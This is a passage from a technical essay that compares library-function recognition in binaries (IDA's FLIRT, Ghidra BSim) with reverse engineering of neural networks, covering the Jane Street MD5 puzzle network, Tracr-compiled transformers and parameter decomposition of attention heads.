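A signature file can contain a great many patterns. The one for version 2 of MFC, a Microsoft library for Windows programs, had 33,634 function names. IDA also tests every byte of the program as a possible start of a library function, so it doesn't need to know the function boundaries first. Comparing every pattern at every byte would take far too long. FLIRT therefore arranges the patterns in a prefix tree, in which patterns that begin with the same bytes share a branch. Hex-Rays illustrates this with four functions from a DOS library, shown here in shortened form:

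```
558BEC
    0E...            _registerbgidriver
    1E
        07...        _biosdisk
        B4
            1A...    _setdta
            2F...    _findfirst
```

All four start with `558BEC`, the 16-bit version of the prologue that sets up a frame pointer. If the next byte in the program is neither `0E` nor `1E`, IDA can discard all four at once. The tree also saves space by storing the shared bytes only once.

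### Telling similar functions apart

Different library functions often have the same first 32 bytes. Hex-Rays gives the example of `chmod`, which changes a file's permissions, and `access`, which checks them. To help tell such functions apart, the signature file also contains a CRC16, a checksum with 65,536 possible values. FLIRT computes it over the bytes from position 33 up to the next variant byte, a span of 20 bytes for `chmod` and 18 for `access`. In `tag`, no variant byte follows position 32, so the checksum would cover the three remaining bytes.

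Sometimes the checksum can't distinguish two functions either. In Hex-Rays' example, `toupper` and `tolower`, which convert a letter to upper or lower case, have the same first 32 bytes. The checksum covers only the next three bytes, because a variant byte follows them, and those three are also the same in both functions. FLIRT then looks further along for a position where the functions differ. It finds one 12 bytes after the end of the checksummed part, where `tolower` has `00` and `toupper` has `FF`, and records this in the signature file.

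The functions `strupr` and `strlwr` convert a whole string. The first calls `toupper` and the second calls `tolower`, and otherwise their code is identical. The only difference between them is in the address of the call, which consists of variant bytes, so no comparison of bytes can separate them. FLIRT records the name of the called function instead. If IDA comes to `strupr` before it has recognized `toupper`, it proceeds as follows:

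1. The bytes match both `strupr` and `strlwr`. IDA looks at the function called from the recorded position, finds that it has no name yet, and postpones the decision.
2. Later in the program, IDA recognizes `toupper` from its bytes, including the `FF`.
3. In a second pass, IDA returns to the postponed function, sees that it calls `toupper`, and names it `strupr`.

If IDA never recognizes `toupper`, it can't name `strupr` either. Hex-Rays' help page *FLAIR match indecision* covers this case, where the bytes match at least one entry but the expected reference is missing.

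Very short functions depend on references even more. Some library functions only call or jump to another function, so their few bytes look the same as each other's. The libraries of one Borland compiler for OS/2 contained 20 of these, including `read` and `write`, which are too important to leave out.

### Collisions and false matches

Some functions have the same bytes and refer to the same names. Hex-Rays calls this a collision. Its standard example is `remove` and `unlink`, which in one C library were two names for the same file-deletion code. Comparing the code could not show which name the programmer had used. The person who makes the signature file chooses which of the functions to include by editing a text file.

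A wrong choice between `remove` and `unlink` would hardly matter to an analyst, since the code deletes a file under either name. Coincidental matches do more harm. Hex-Rays gives the example of a five-instruction function that sets up a frame pointer, puts zero in the return register, and returns. A library may have such a function with a specific name and purpose, but unrelated programs contain many functions that return zero. If the signature file included it, IDA would put the library's name on many of them.

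Hex-Rays considers a false match worse than a miss. An analyst who sees a placeholder such as `sub_401140` knows that nobody has identified the function, but one who sees a plausible wrong name may skip the function they were looking for. A false match can also lead to others. If IDA wrongly named a function `toupper`, it could then misname a caller `strupr`.

FLIRT accepts more misses to avoid false matches. It leaves out functions shorter than four bytes unless they refer to an external name. It also records the references of short functions and requires them to match, although this means it recognizes fewer functions. Hex-Rays reported that FLIRT made no false matches in the "Hello, world!" program and named every function except one, which was a single jump. This was a very small test by the method's own developers, and they expected false matches to turn up eventually.

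### Identifying the compiler first

Different compilers' libraries can contain functions that happen to look alike. To reduce the risk of confusing them, Hex-Rays made a separate signature file for each compiler. IDA therefore had to identify the compiler that produced a program before it could choose a file.

IDA identifies the compiler by looking at the program's entry point. Execution begins there in startup code from the compiler's library, which prepares the program and then calls `main`. The entry point is easy to find even in a stripped binary, because the operating system needs its address to run the program. IDA compares the code there with a special file of startup signatures. A match identifies the compiler and therefore the signature file to use for the rest of the program.

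The startup code also leads to `main`, where the programmer's own code usually begins. The route differs between compilers and kinds of program, so the signature file includes instructions for following it, which Hex-Rays had to write by hand.

IDA still narrows down the compiler similarly for some newer languages. According to Hex-Rays' *IDA 9.1*, that version detects which release of Rust produced a program and can then generate signatures for it. *Automatically Mining Program Build Information via Signature Matching* (2013) describes a scanner meant only to identify how a program was built. It searches programs for traces of particular compilers and libraries, using the matching engine of ClamAV, an antivirus program. ClamAV normally stops at the first match, so the scanner blanks out each matched area and runs the engine again until it finds no more matches.

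### Following references with FLIRT 2.0

IDA 9.5 introduced FLIRT 2.0. According to Hex-Rays' *Overview* of FLIRT, signatures in the new format, version 11, record the references that a library function makes, so when a function matches, IDA can also name the code and data it refers to.

If the signature for `tag` were in this format and matched the code at `401140`, IDA could read the two call addresses in that code. The signature would record that the first call goes to `write_pair` and the second to `checksum`, so IDA could give these names to the functions at `401190` and `4011c0`. The analyst would then know that `sub_4011c0` computes a checksum, even though IDA had not compared its bytes with a stored pattern.

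The original method uses references in the opposite direction. It names `strupr` only if `toupper` already has a name, whereas FLIRT 2.0 can name a function because of what calls it. FLIRT 2.0 can therefore name helper functions that never had a signature of their own, as well as a library's global variables, tables and strings. The original FLIRT ignored data, apart from one table that the character-handling functions use. False matches are more harmful in the new version, because each one can put wrong names on everything that the real library function refers to.

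Older signature files still work, but they don't contain the new references. Converting an old file to the new format doesn't add them, so somebody has to process the original library again.

### Matching code after recompilation

A FLIRT pattern depends on how the function was compiled. Compiling `tag` without optimization would change its first byte from `53` to `55` (`push rbp`), so the match would fail at that byte even though the function would still do the same thing.

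Ghidra's Function ID feature hashes each function's code and requires an exact match with a hash in its database. Pen Test Partners' *Fuzzy matching with Ghidra BSim* points out that this needs a new database when the target processor or the compiler's settings change. People who analyse firmware, the software built into devices, rarely know these details.

BSim, which the US National Security Agency released for Ghidra in December 2023, tolerates such changes. Ghidra's *Introduction to BSim* explains that the decompiler produces a list of features for every function, each representing a small piece of the function's data flow or control flow. The features leave out register names, data types and the values of constants. For `tag`, they might reflect that the function adds one of its arguments to the result of a call and returns the sum, which is true with or without optimization. BSim stores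 the features as hashes. Quarkslab's *BSIM explained once and for all* describes how BSim then scores the similarity of two functions from 0 to 1.

This tolerance makes the results less definite. Two functions that differ only in a constant can get the same features, and the analyst has to decide how much similarity is enough. When Trellix ran BSim on the qBit malware, some functions matched several entries with different names. Often the names differed only because Go's developers had moved a function from one package to another. Trellix's script then added only the prefix "golang" to the placeholder name, which was enough to mark the function as runtime code. In other cases the names belonged to different functions, and an analyst had to decide from the context.

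Other tools use machine learning to measure similarity. *A Large Scale Study of AI-based Binary Function Similarity Detection Techniques* (2025) tested several of them on code from different compilers, optimization levels and processor architectures. For each of 1,000 functions, a tool ranked a pool of candidates by similarity and was scored on how high it placed the correct one. Two tools, HermesSim and DEJINA, did well in every setting. But every pool included the correct function. When an analyst examines an unknown binary, the database may not contain a match, and the ranking will still put some function first.

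### Two conditions for a match

FLIRT works because compiling the same source code with the same compiler and settings produces nearly the same bytes each time. The differences are mostly in the variant bytes, whose positions the object file lists. Some linkers cause other differences. Hex-Rays describes one that replaced one form of call with three shorter instructions, which had the same effect but no longer matched the pattern. Inlining also defeats FLIRT. Ghidra and Hex-Rays' decompiler have other features for recognizing inlined library code, but these too rely on stored patterns and work less well at higher optimization levels.

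Library code also often stays the same from one version to the next. To build its database, Trellix processed 170.6 million functions from many versions of 13 runtimes and libraries. It left out 61.5 million (36%) as duplicates, and attributes the duplication mainly to the small changes between successive versions.

FLIRT also requires that somebody has a copy of the library with its function names, because a pattern without a name would show only that two programs contain the same code. Meeting this requirement takes a lot of continuing work. The signatures that Hex-Rays released with IDA 9.0 covered Go from version 1.10 to 1.23, five versions of Rust, and dozens of Linux packages for up to 11 processor architectures. BSim needs fewer copies, but it still needs some. *Evaluating Matches and Applying Information*, a Ghidra tutorial, uses names from object files with debugging information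 to identify functions in a stripped copy of the database program PostgreSQL.

If no suitable copy of the library exists, an analyst can sometimes make one. Hex-Rays' *Generating signatures for Nim and other non-C programming languages* advises investigators to work out which library a program uses, compile it with the right settings, and generate signatures from the result. An IDA plugin called makesig can also create signatures from functions that an analyst named during earlier reverse engineering, which helps when a new version of the same malware appears. Signatures cannot identify code that the analyst is seeing for the first time, which is usually the code of most interest.

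### The four questions applied to library code

Library code is recognizable as a side effect of how programs are built. Programmers link the same functions into many programs unchanged, and compilers translate the same source in the same way each time. Programs need calling conventions to work, but they don't need this regularity. A library compiled with different settings works normally but no longer matches its signature.

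An exact signature matches in any program that contains the same build of the library, but may fail on a different build. Similarity matching can also recognize code built with other compilers or for other processors, but with less certainty. Nanda's plan to fingerprint the parts of small networks would provide labelled examples, much as makesig does. But training from a new seed doesn't reproduce the same weights, so recognizing any part that recurs would require a more tolerant test.

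Recognition takes little time once the signatures exist. Hex-Rays says its current tool can scan and apply many signature files in seconds. The people who collect and label the libraries do most of the work, and every later user of the signatures benefits from it.

A correct match gives the analyst the function's name. Hex-Rays didn't intend FLIRT to describe a function's arguments or behaviour, so the analyst infers those from the library's documentation. This inference is strong but not certain, because FLIRT doesn't compare every byte of a long function. If a malware author changed a few instructions near the end of a library function, IDA could still match the beginning and give the altered function its original name.

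## Networks built by a compiler: the MD5 puzzle and Tracr

A few neural networks were not trained. Someone decided what each part should compute and set the weights to match, so these networks have a known design, much as a program has source code. An analyst can try software reverse engineering methods on them directly and see which methods still work when the program consists of matrices.

### A puzzle and its last two layers

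Jane Street, a trading firm, published one of these networks as a puzzle. Solvers got a file with every weight, one example (the input "vegetable dog" gives 0), and a hint to start with the last two layers. The network gave 0 for almost any text. Its designers made sure that nobody could find a better input by backpropagating from the output.

In Jane Street's account, a university student named Alex plotted the last layer and saw that its weights were integers. The weights in the rest of the network turned out to be integers too. Training would be very unlikely to produce integer weights throughout, so a person must have designed the network. The last layer had 48 weights in three groups of 16. The layer before it held three copies of the same 16 numbers, with biases that differed by 1 from copy to copy.

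Alex worked out that these two layers test whether two 16-byte values are equal. Write v for one byte that the network has computed and x for the fixed byte it should match. ReLU is the function that turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves other numbers alone. For each byte, the layers compute:

```
ReLU(v - x - 1) - 2 · ReLU(v - x) + ReLU(v - x + 1)
```

| Value of v | The three terms | Result |
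|---|---|---|
| x − 1 | 0 − 0 + 0 | 0 |
| x | 0 − 0 + 1 | 1 |
| x + 1 | 0 − 2 + 2 | 0 |

For any smaller v, all three terms are 0, and for any larger v they cancel. The last layer sums the 16 results and adds a bias of −15, so the final neuron is active only if all 16 bytes match.

This works like a compiler idiom, a characteristic sequence that stands for a common operation. Once Alex recognized it, he knew the network compares a computed value with a stored one, and he could read the stored value from the biases. He still knew nothing about the roughly 2,500 linear layers that produce the computed value.

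### From 2 million nodes to a known function

Alex spent hours tracing connections by hand without finding a part he could understand. He then rewrote the network as an integer linear program, a set of linear constraints on whole numbers, with an extra variable for each ReLU to record whether its input was negative. A solver could in principle find an input that satisfied all the constraints, but it did not finish.

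He therefore tried to make the network smaller. In about 1,500 layers, 80% of the neurons only passed a value on. A network that runs strictly layer by layer needs such neurons, because a number computed in layer 10 and used in layer 300 has to get through every layer in between. Alex used three main rules:

- If a neuron has one input, with a weight of exactly 1, merge it with that input.
- If all of a neuron's incoming weights are positive, its ReLU never has a negative number to remove, so connect its inputs directly to the next layer.
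- If two neurons in a layer have identical inputs, merge them.

He applied these and similar rules repeatedly, which shrank the program from about 2 million nodes to 75,000. The rules don't change the output because every input and weight is an integer. In a trained network, hardly any weight is exactly 1 or 0, so the same rules would remove very little, and looser rules would change the output.

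The solver still didn't finish. Alex calculated the largest value each node could take and found that many could only be 0 or 1. This let him switch to a SAT solver, which searches for true-or-false values that satisfy a set of conditions. After a day it had cut 200,000 variables to 20,000, but it got no further.

Alex then reasoned that the puzzle's author had probably used a function that is hard to run backwards, since the puzzle was solvable but had defeated a solver. The standard examples are hash functions, which turn a text into a number of fixed size. A plot of the layer widths showed a pattern 48 layers long that repeated exactly 32 times. Alex asked ChatGPT whether any common hash functions use 32 blocks of computation, and it turned out that nearly all do, so the clue was fairly weak. MD5, the function he eventually identified, has 64 steps, so each block presumably contains two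 of them.

Alex then ran a much stronger test. He entered a text, computed several common hashes of it with ordinary software, and compared them with the values in the second-to-last layer. Only MD5 matched. He now needed a text whose MD5 hash was the stored value. The designers had left hints that it was two lowercase English words separated by a space, so he could try pairs of words. A list of the 10,000 most popular words didn't contain both words, but a longer list did.

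Much of this is ordinary reverse engineering. Alex removed boilerplate, noticed that one block of code occurred 32 times, as it does when a compiler unrolls a loop, and matched the whole to a known routine. FLIRT signatures identify routines by stored patterns, but nobody had a pattern for MD5 written in ReLU neurons, so Alex had to run the network and compare what it computed with MD5.

### The bug nobody intended

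That comparison covered only the texts he tried. Alex noticed that the network produced the wrong MD5 hash for inputs longer than 32 characters. He spent two days finding out why, hoping the fault would help him reverse the hash.

He had Gemini write an ordinary MD5 program, recorded the values of its variables, and searched the 32 blocks for neurons with the same values. Some groups of neurons corresponded exactly to variables, and others held intermediate results. Using these matches, he traced the fault to the first seven layers, which compute the length of the text.

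MD5 adds the message's length in bits to the end of the message. Rivest's *RFC 1321* specifies that the length is stored as two 32-bit words, with the low-order word first. A text of 48 characters has 384 bits, or 128 + 1 × 256, so the first four bytes of the length should be 128, 1, 0, 0. The network had 384, 0, 0, 0, which was possible because a neuron that represents a byte can hold values too large for an actual byte. Later layers converted the 384 to bits and got 1 in each of the seven higher places and 130 in the lowest.

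Alex reported this to Jane Street and learned that the bug was an accident. The bug didn't help solve the puzzle, but it shows how a label can mislead. Somebody who named the network "MD5" after testing only short texts would have been wrong about longer ones.

### Compiling a small program with Tracr

Jane Street doesn't describe how it generated the weights, though the 32 identical blocks suggest that it used a program. Other constructed networks come from a public compiler. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presented this tool, which turns programs in a language called RASP into transformer weights. *Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced RASP as a way to reason about what transformers can compute.

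RASP has two main kinds of operation. An elementwise operation computes something at each position separately, as an MLP layer does. A select-aggregate operation first marks which positions each position may read from and then averages a variable over them, as an attention head does. This program calculates what fraction of the tokens so far are "x":

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
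frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

Tracr compiles it in six steps:

1. It draws a graph of which variables depend on which. Here `frac_prevs` depends on `is_x` and on the positions.
2. It works out the values that each variable can take, which is possible because the vocabulary and the maximum length are finite.
3. It translates each operation separately, using a library of hand-designed parts. The first line becomes an MLP, and the other two become one attention head.
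4. It assigns the parts to layers. The architecture alternates attention and MLP layers and starts with attention, so the result has four layers, of which the first and last do nothing.
5. It gives each variable its own directions in the residual stream, at right angles to all the others, and reserves them throughout the network.
6. It fills in the weight matrices.

The compiled network's stream has 14 dimensions. Twelve hold the input: which token is at this position, which position it is, and a constant 1. The other two hold `is_x` and `frac_prevs`. For the tokens x, a, c, x, after a special token that marks the beginning of the sequence, some of the directions contain these values:

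| Direction | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `tokens:x` (from the start) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| `tokens:a` (from the start) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| `is_x` (after the first MLP) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| `frac_prevs` (after the second attention layer) | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The head's QK matrix gives a score of 100 to the current position and those before it, and 0 to later ones. Softmax turns these scores into almost exactly equal weights for the selected positions. At c, the head gives a weight of 1/3 each to x, a and c, whose `is_x` values are 1, 0 and 0. The OV matrix reads from the `is_x` direction and writes the average, 1/3, to the `frac_prevs` direction. The beginning-of-sequence token gets a score of 50, so the head attends to it only if the program has selected nothing else.

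An analyst who knows these conventions can read each variable from a fixed place, which is easier than finding variables in a binary. In the machine code for `tag`, the register `edx` held first `base` and then `count`, whereas Tracr never reuses a direction for a second variable. Tracr also aligns variables with the stream's coordinates, though Lindner and colleagues point out that someone could rotate the stream to hide the program.

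### What researchers use compiled networks for

The main use of compiled networks is to test interpretability tools. A researcher can check a tool's explanation of a compiled network against the program it was compiled from, whereas nobody knows for certain whether an explanation of a trained network is right.

*Same Function, Different Mechanism* (2026) uses two compiled programs for a harder version of this test. The programs give the same output at all 98 positions in the 30 possible strings of a's and b's up to four letters long, but they work differently inside. A tool that examines only outputs can't tell them apart. Alex's test had the same limitation, because it showed that the network computed MD5 hashes but not how.

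Compiled networks may also be too easy to interpret. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *InterpBench* that most of their weights and activations are zero, and that their features never share directions, whereas features in trained networks often seem to. They therefore trained new networks to contain the same circuits. During training, they replaced the activations of one part of the network with those from another input. If the part belonged to the circuit, the output had to change as the Tracr network's did; otherwise, it had to stay the same.

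The resulting collection has 86 networks, 85 with Tracr circuits and one with a simplified circuit from research on GPT-2. Their weights look much more like those of normally trained networks. In tests on 16 of them, a circuit-finding method called ACDC clearly outperformed one rival method, after an earlier comparison of the two had been inconclusive. But each network does only one task and has too few features to need shared directions, so the collection still lacks one of the main difficulties of trained models. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) also uses compiled networks and more realistic versions of them, but to compare interpretations between networks.

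### How far trained networks resemble them

Lindner and colleagues took a compiled program that sorts numbers and compressed its residual stream into fewer dimensions. They used gradient descent to train only the compression matrix, with a loss that penalized any departure from the original layer outputs. The compressed network sorted almost perfectly, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the originals (1 would mean the same direction).

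The difference came from one variable, the position to which each token should move. Tracr had used a separate direction for each possible position, while the compressed network seemed to use a single direction and store the position as a number. So a little training was enough to replace the compiler's encoding, even though the loss favoured keeping it. But the researchers had forced the network to save space, so the result doesn't show that training alone would have replaced the encoding.

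Trained networks can nevertheless learn short RASP-like programs. Earlier tools tried to recover programs from Tracr's output, but Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, worked with small transformers they had trained in the normal way. Their method rewrites the whole transformer as a program, which can be enormous, then removes every line that makes little difference. For one four-layer model that finds the most frequent character in a string, this cut the program from 16,201,616 lines to three.

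Huang and colleagues counted a decompilation as successful if the program gave the same answers as the model on at least 90% of inputs. Whether it succeeded depended largely on whether the model still worked on inputs longer than those in training:

| Tasks | Models that handled longer inputs | Models that did not |
|---|---|---|
| 11 algorithmic tasks | 8 of 8 decompiled | 0 of 3 decompiled |
| 17 formal languages | 9 of 14 decompiled | 0 of 3 decompiled |

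Different seeds often led to similar programs, though the seed also affected whether a model could handle longer inputs. This is good evidence that training can produce the same algorithm a programmer would write, but weaker evidence for conventions. The method has to use each model's own embedding matrices to find its variables, because no rule fixes where they are. *Thinking Like Transformers* had also compared trained transformers with RASP programs for the same tasks. According to *Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability* (2024), the similarity of their attention patterns varied, and for reversing a string they matched only partly.

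### Trained networks in executable files

Deep-learning compilers such as TVM and Glow, which are easy to confuse with Tracr, turn a trained network into machine code that runs efficiently on a particular processor. Training has already set the weights, and the compiler only determines how to store them and calculate with them.

*Decompiling x86 Deep Neural Network Executables* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2022) presents BTD, a tool that reverses this process. A disassembler first divides the file into functions. Each function usually implements one operator, such as a convolution, or several that the compiler has merged. BTD uses a small neural network to identify the operators from the function's instructions. It then runs the program and connects two operators when one reads its input from where the other wrote its output.

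BTD finds an operator's dimensions by deriving a formula for one of the operator's outputs in terms of memory addresses. Suppose each number takes up four bytes, and a convolution combines the inputs at relative addresses 0, 4, 12 and 16. The first two are neighbours, and so are the last two, so the convolution covers a 2×2 square. The second row starts 12 bytes after the first, so the input is three numbers wide.

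BTD recovered correct specifications from 59 of 65 files, and experienced users could quickly fix three of the others. Files that call a ready-made library for their calculations are easier to decompile, because the library code is the same from model to model and an analyst can recognize it much as IDA recognizes C functions. *NeuroDeX* (2025) extends this kind of decompilation to other processor architectures and to quantized models, whose weights have lower precision.

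This is real decompilation, and it works because a compiler produced the file. But it outputs a list of operators with their weights, which is what solvers of the Jane Street puzzle started with. It doesn't explain what any of those weights do.

### The four questions applied to constructed networks

The regularities in these networks come from their designers. Tracr's developers chose where variables go and what an attention head does when it has nothing to select, and the puzzle's author chose the equality test. Networks built from matrices and ReLUs can therefore follow conventions. If trained networks lack them, the reason must lie in training, which rewards good predictions, not a consistent layout.

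Such a layout can be added even to a trained language model. In *A CPU Inside an LLM*, Sah (2026) added 1,140 coordinates to the residual stream of IBM's Granite 4.2 3B, reserved them for a hand-constructed arithmetic circuit, and reported 99.17% accuracy on six-digit arithmetic without further training. This figure is one independent researcher's own measurement. The result also doesn't show that a whole language model could work like a Tracr network, since the model may need more variables than its residual stream has dimensions. But conventions don't require a permanent place for every variable, and calling conventions use a few registers that programs constantly reuse.

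These conventions are closer to a single compiler's own practices than to an ABI. Tracr's conventions apply to every network it compiles, but Jane Street's network follows different ones, and the two don't need to work together. According to Sah, Tracr's constructions also don't fit current language models, partly because those models rescale the stream before each layer reads it.

It is easy to tell that a network was constructed. Alex could tell from his first plot. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) describes small game-playing networks whose weights were written directly by language models, one of which had only 815 non-zero weights out of 20,486. Working out what a constructed network does can still take days, unless the analyst has the compiler's labels.

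With those labels, an analyst can say what a Tracr network computes for every input that its vocabulary and maximum length allow. Alex's match established the contents of the second-to-last layer only for the texts he had tried, and he had to trace the length calculation neuron by neuron to find where the match failed.

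## Where one function ends: attention heads and a decomposed language model

Unlike a Tracr network, a normally trained transformer has no labels showing what each attention head does. If each head were a function in the programmer's sense, an analyst could at least start with a complete list of functions.

### What makes a head look like a function

An attention head has fixed weights, a defined input and a defined output, and the architecture sets its boundaries. In a layer with six heads of 128 dimensions each, the first 128 rows of the query matrix belong to head 0, the next 128 to head 1, and so on. A few lines of code can therefore list a transformer's heads without error, whereas even the best tools for finding functions in stripped binaries miss some and report others that don't exist.

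The boundary also limits what a head can do. Each head works in a small subspace of the residual stream and has a single set of attention weights for each position. Two jobs that need information from different places must split those weights, so training may favor putting them in different heads.

In a small enough model, each attention head can do exactly one job. In *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, Christensen and Smith (2025) trained a transformer with two layers and one head per layer to find an earlier copy of a special token and output the token that had followed it. This takes two steps of moving information, and each head learned one of them. But with only one head per layer, the model could not spread a step over several heads.

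### Why the boundary can mislead

A compiler emits instructions for a function that already exists in the source code. By contrast, engineers fix the boundaries of attention heads before training, when the heads don't yet do anything, and training does little to keep a job inside one head. All the heads in a layer read the same stream, and the model adds up their outputs, so three heads that each do a third of a job can have the same effect as one head that does all of it. A head can also do different jobs on different text.

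Researchers usually test what a head contributes by ablating it, but the rest of the network may compensate. Later heads read a stream that lacks the removed head's output, and some of them often contribute more to the same prediction as a result. Interpretability researchers call this self-repair. Suppose one head adds 3 to the score of the correct next token and a later head adds 1. If the later head adds 2.5 once the first is removed, the score falls by only 1.5, and the first head looks half as important as it was. The rescaling of the stream before each layer can have a similar effect, because it enlarges the remaining contributions when a large one is missing. The compensation is usually partial and varies from one input to another.

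Removing a function from a program normally breaks the code that calls it. If an analyst replaced the call to `checksum` in `tag` with instructions that do nothing, `tag` would add `base` to whatever number `write_pair` had left in `eax`. No other function would start computing checksums. Some programs have fallbacks, but a programmer has to write them. In a network, fallbacks can arise without anyone planning them, so even if the model still works without a head, an analyst can't conclude that the head is unimportant.

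### Dividing the weights instead

If heads are the wrong units, an analyst can instead try parameter decomposition, which divides the network's weights without regard to the borders between heads. The first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), split a network into components that each had as many parameters as the whole network. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, described this as too computationally demanding for large models. APD also required the user to choose in advance how many components an input should need, and it estimated their importance from gradients, which are often a poor guide to what happens when a component is removed.

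Their replacement, SPD, divides each weight matrix into rank-one matrices called subcomponents:

```
W ≈ U_1 V_1^T + U_2 V_2^T + ... + U_C V_C^T
```

Given an activation vector x, subcomponent c takes the dot product of x with V_c and adds that multiple of U_c to the output. It therefore reads from one direction and writes to one direction. There can be more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns, which matters if the network packs more mechanisms into a matrix than the matrix has dimensions.

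Infinitely many sets of subcomponents add up to the same matrix. To choose among them, SPD looks for a set in which each input needs only a few. A training step works roughly like this:

1. A helper network gives every subcomponent an importance g between 0 and 1 for the current input.
2. SPD multiplies each subcomponent by a random number between g and 1. A subcomponent with importance 1 stays as it is, while one with importance 0 may shrink by any amount or disappear.
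3. It runs the model with the altered weights and compares the predictions with the original ones.
4. It adjusts the subcomponents and the helper network to bring the predictions closer together, while pushing the importances towards 0.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, published by the AI company Goodfire and its collaborators in April 2026, changed the second step. Random removal tests typical cases and can miss the worst ones, so the new method, VPD, also uses an adversary, an optimizer that searches for the combination of removals that damages the predictions most. VPD then trains the subcomponents to withstand those removals. A remainder term makes the sum of the parts exactly equal to the original weights, and a further penalty encourages VPD to split any subcomponent that combines unrelated jobs.

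Testing many combinations of removals is stricter than removing everything unimportant at once. Suppose one subcomponent adds 5 to some quantity and another subtracts 5. Removing both changes nothing, so a test that only removed them together would class both as unimportant. Removing only one changes the result by 5, so VPD has to count both as important. The stricter test also rules out a solution with a separate subcomponent for every training text, where all the others are classed as unimportant for that text. The adversary could switch some of the others back on, which would ruin the prediction.

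### The decomposed model

The Goodfire team trained a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters and six attention heads per layer on part of the Pile, a large text dataset. They divided its 24 attention and MLP matrices into 38,912 subcomponents, only about 10,000 of which ended up being used. On average, the model needed 205 of these for each token.

The table shows how well the decomposed model predicts text. Lower loss is better. The last column gives the share of its training that the original model had completed when it reached the same loss.

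| Subcomponents in use | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant ones reduced at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Unimportant ones removed | 2.94 | 12% |

The model had reached a loss of 2.94 after about an eighth of its training, and the rest of the training lowered it to 2.71. The few subcomponents that VPD marks as important therefore account for much of the model's behaviour but leave out many of its later improvements.

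Most query and key subcomponents in layer 1, the second of the four layers, have sizeable weights in several heads, and none is confined to a single head. This is only weak evidence that several heads carry out one function together, because a subcomponent could have weights in a head without doing anything useful there. The team therefore traced particular behaviours.

### Attending to the previous token

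Many language models have a head that mostly attends to the token just before the current one. In the decomposed model, this is head 1 of layer 1, which gives that token around 60% of its attention on average. An analyst who treated heads as functions might label it a "previous-token head" and analyze it no further.

Other heads in the layer also attend to the previous token, though less strongly. To find out whether they share a mechanism, the team divided the attention score into contributions from pairs of subcomponents, one from the query matrix and one from the key matrix:

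```
contribution = (V_Q · x_i) × (U_Q^T R U_K) × (V_K · x_j)
```

The first factor measures how strongly the query subcomponent responds at the current position i, and the last measures how strongly the key subcomponent responds at the earlier position j. The middle factor depends on the weights in each head and on R, a rotation that encodes the distance between the positions. An analyst can therefore calculate from the weights the distances at which the middle factor is largest for a given pair of subcomponents in each head.

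Query subcomponent 316 and key subcomponent 329 are the largest in their matrices, and they are important on 96.7% and 99.8% of tokens, respectively. In head 1 and several other heads, the pair's middle factor is strongest at short distances and weak or negative at long ones.

The team then removed query subcomponents one at a time. Removing number 316 sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them strongly, while removing any of the others made no visible difference. Attention to recent tokens also collapsed across the heads when the team subtracted only this pair's contribution from the attention scores on individual prompts. This is good evidence that the heads share one mechanism for attending to recent tokens.

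But they don't all copy the same information. The team compared the parts of the stream that different heads read and write, and found little more overlap than between random matrices. One possible reason is that several heads can carry more information about the previous token than a single 128-dimensional head can. The measured effects were small, and the team treats this explanation as tentative.

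Head 1 also takes part in a second behaviour, attending to boundaries in the text. Key subcomponent 119 responds to punctuation, brackets, line breaks and some common connecting words, and together with query subcomponent 316 it directs attention to them. Head 4 attends to boundaries many tokens back, while heads 0 and 5 attend to those only a few tokens back. The team didn't trace what later layers do with this information, but suggested it could help the model close brackets or continue lists.

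The same query subcomponent is involved in both behaviours, so a subcomponent isn't a function with a single job either. In these examples, the best candidate for a function is a pair of subcomponents, together with the information the heads then copy. Some pairs work mostly within one or two heads. For example, one pair that links verbs such as "is" and "seems" to an earlier "it" works mainly in head 3 and slightly in head 5, though it sometimes links a verb to an unrelated "it" in a previous sentence.

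### How much belongs to one behaviour

Finding the boundary of a behaviour that runs through the whole network is harder. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. The team looked for the smallest set of subcomponents that could make this prediction. They first removed everything else, then trained the set to withstand random and adversarial removals.

| Subcomponents kept | Probability of "her" with the rest removed | With the rest removed adversarially |
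|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.895 | less than 0.0005 |
| 150 | 1.000 | 0.443 |

The six parts are easy to understand. Four carry the information that "princess" is female to the next position, and the other two respond to the verb "lost" and favour a pronoun. Together, the six predict "her" more confidently than the whole model does, which is a warning sign. The search had removed irrelevant parts, but also computation that favoured other words and the parts that normally suppress it.

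The larger set includes more of that computation, though the team didn't try to explain all 150 subcomponents. For the matching sentence about a prince, the same method found 160 subcomponents, 95 of which were also in the set of 150 at the same positions. Two calls to a C function run the same instructions, apart from the branches they take, but these two uses of what seems to be one mechanism share only some of their subcomponents. How many they share depends partly on how the analyst tests the mechanism.

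Another prompt shows how simple removal can hide a necessary step. After `< u , v`, the model gives the closing `>` a probability of 0.547. Removing the attention subcomponents that the team had traced in layer 1's output at the last position lowered the probability to 0.015, so later layers didn't compensate. But in the reduced network, where everything else had been removed, the prediction stayed near 1.000 without these subcomponents. The team expects similar errors in much of the earlier work on circuits, since most of it used no adversary.

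### One decomposition or many

Transcoders are a more established way of dividing a network. A transcoder is a replacement for an MLP layer that learns to reproduce the layer's output using many more units, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers then study these units instead of the original neurons.

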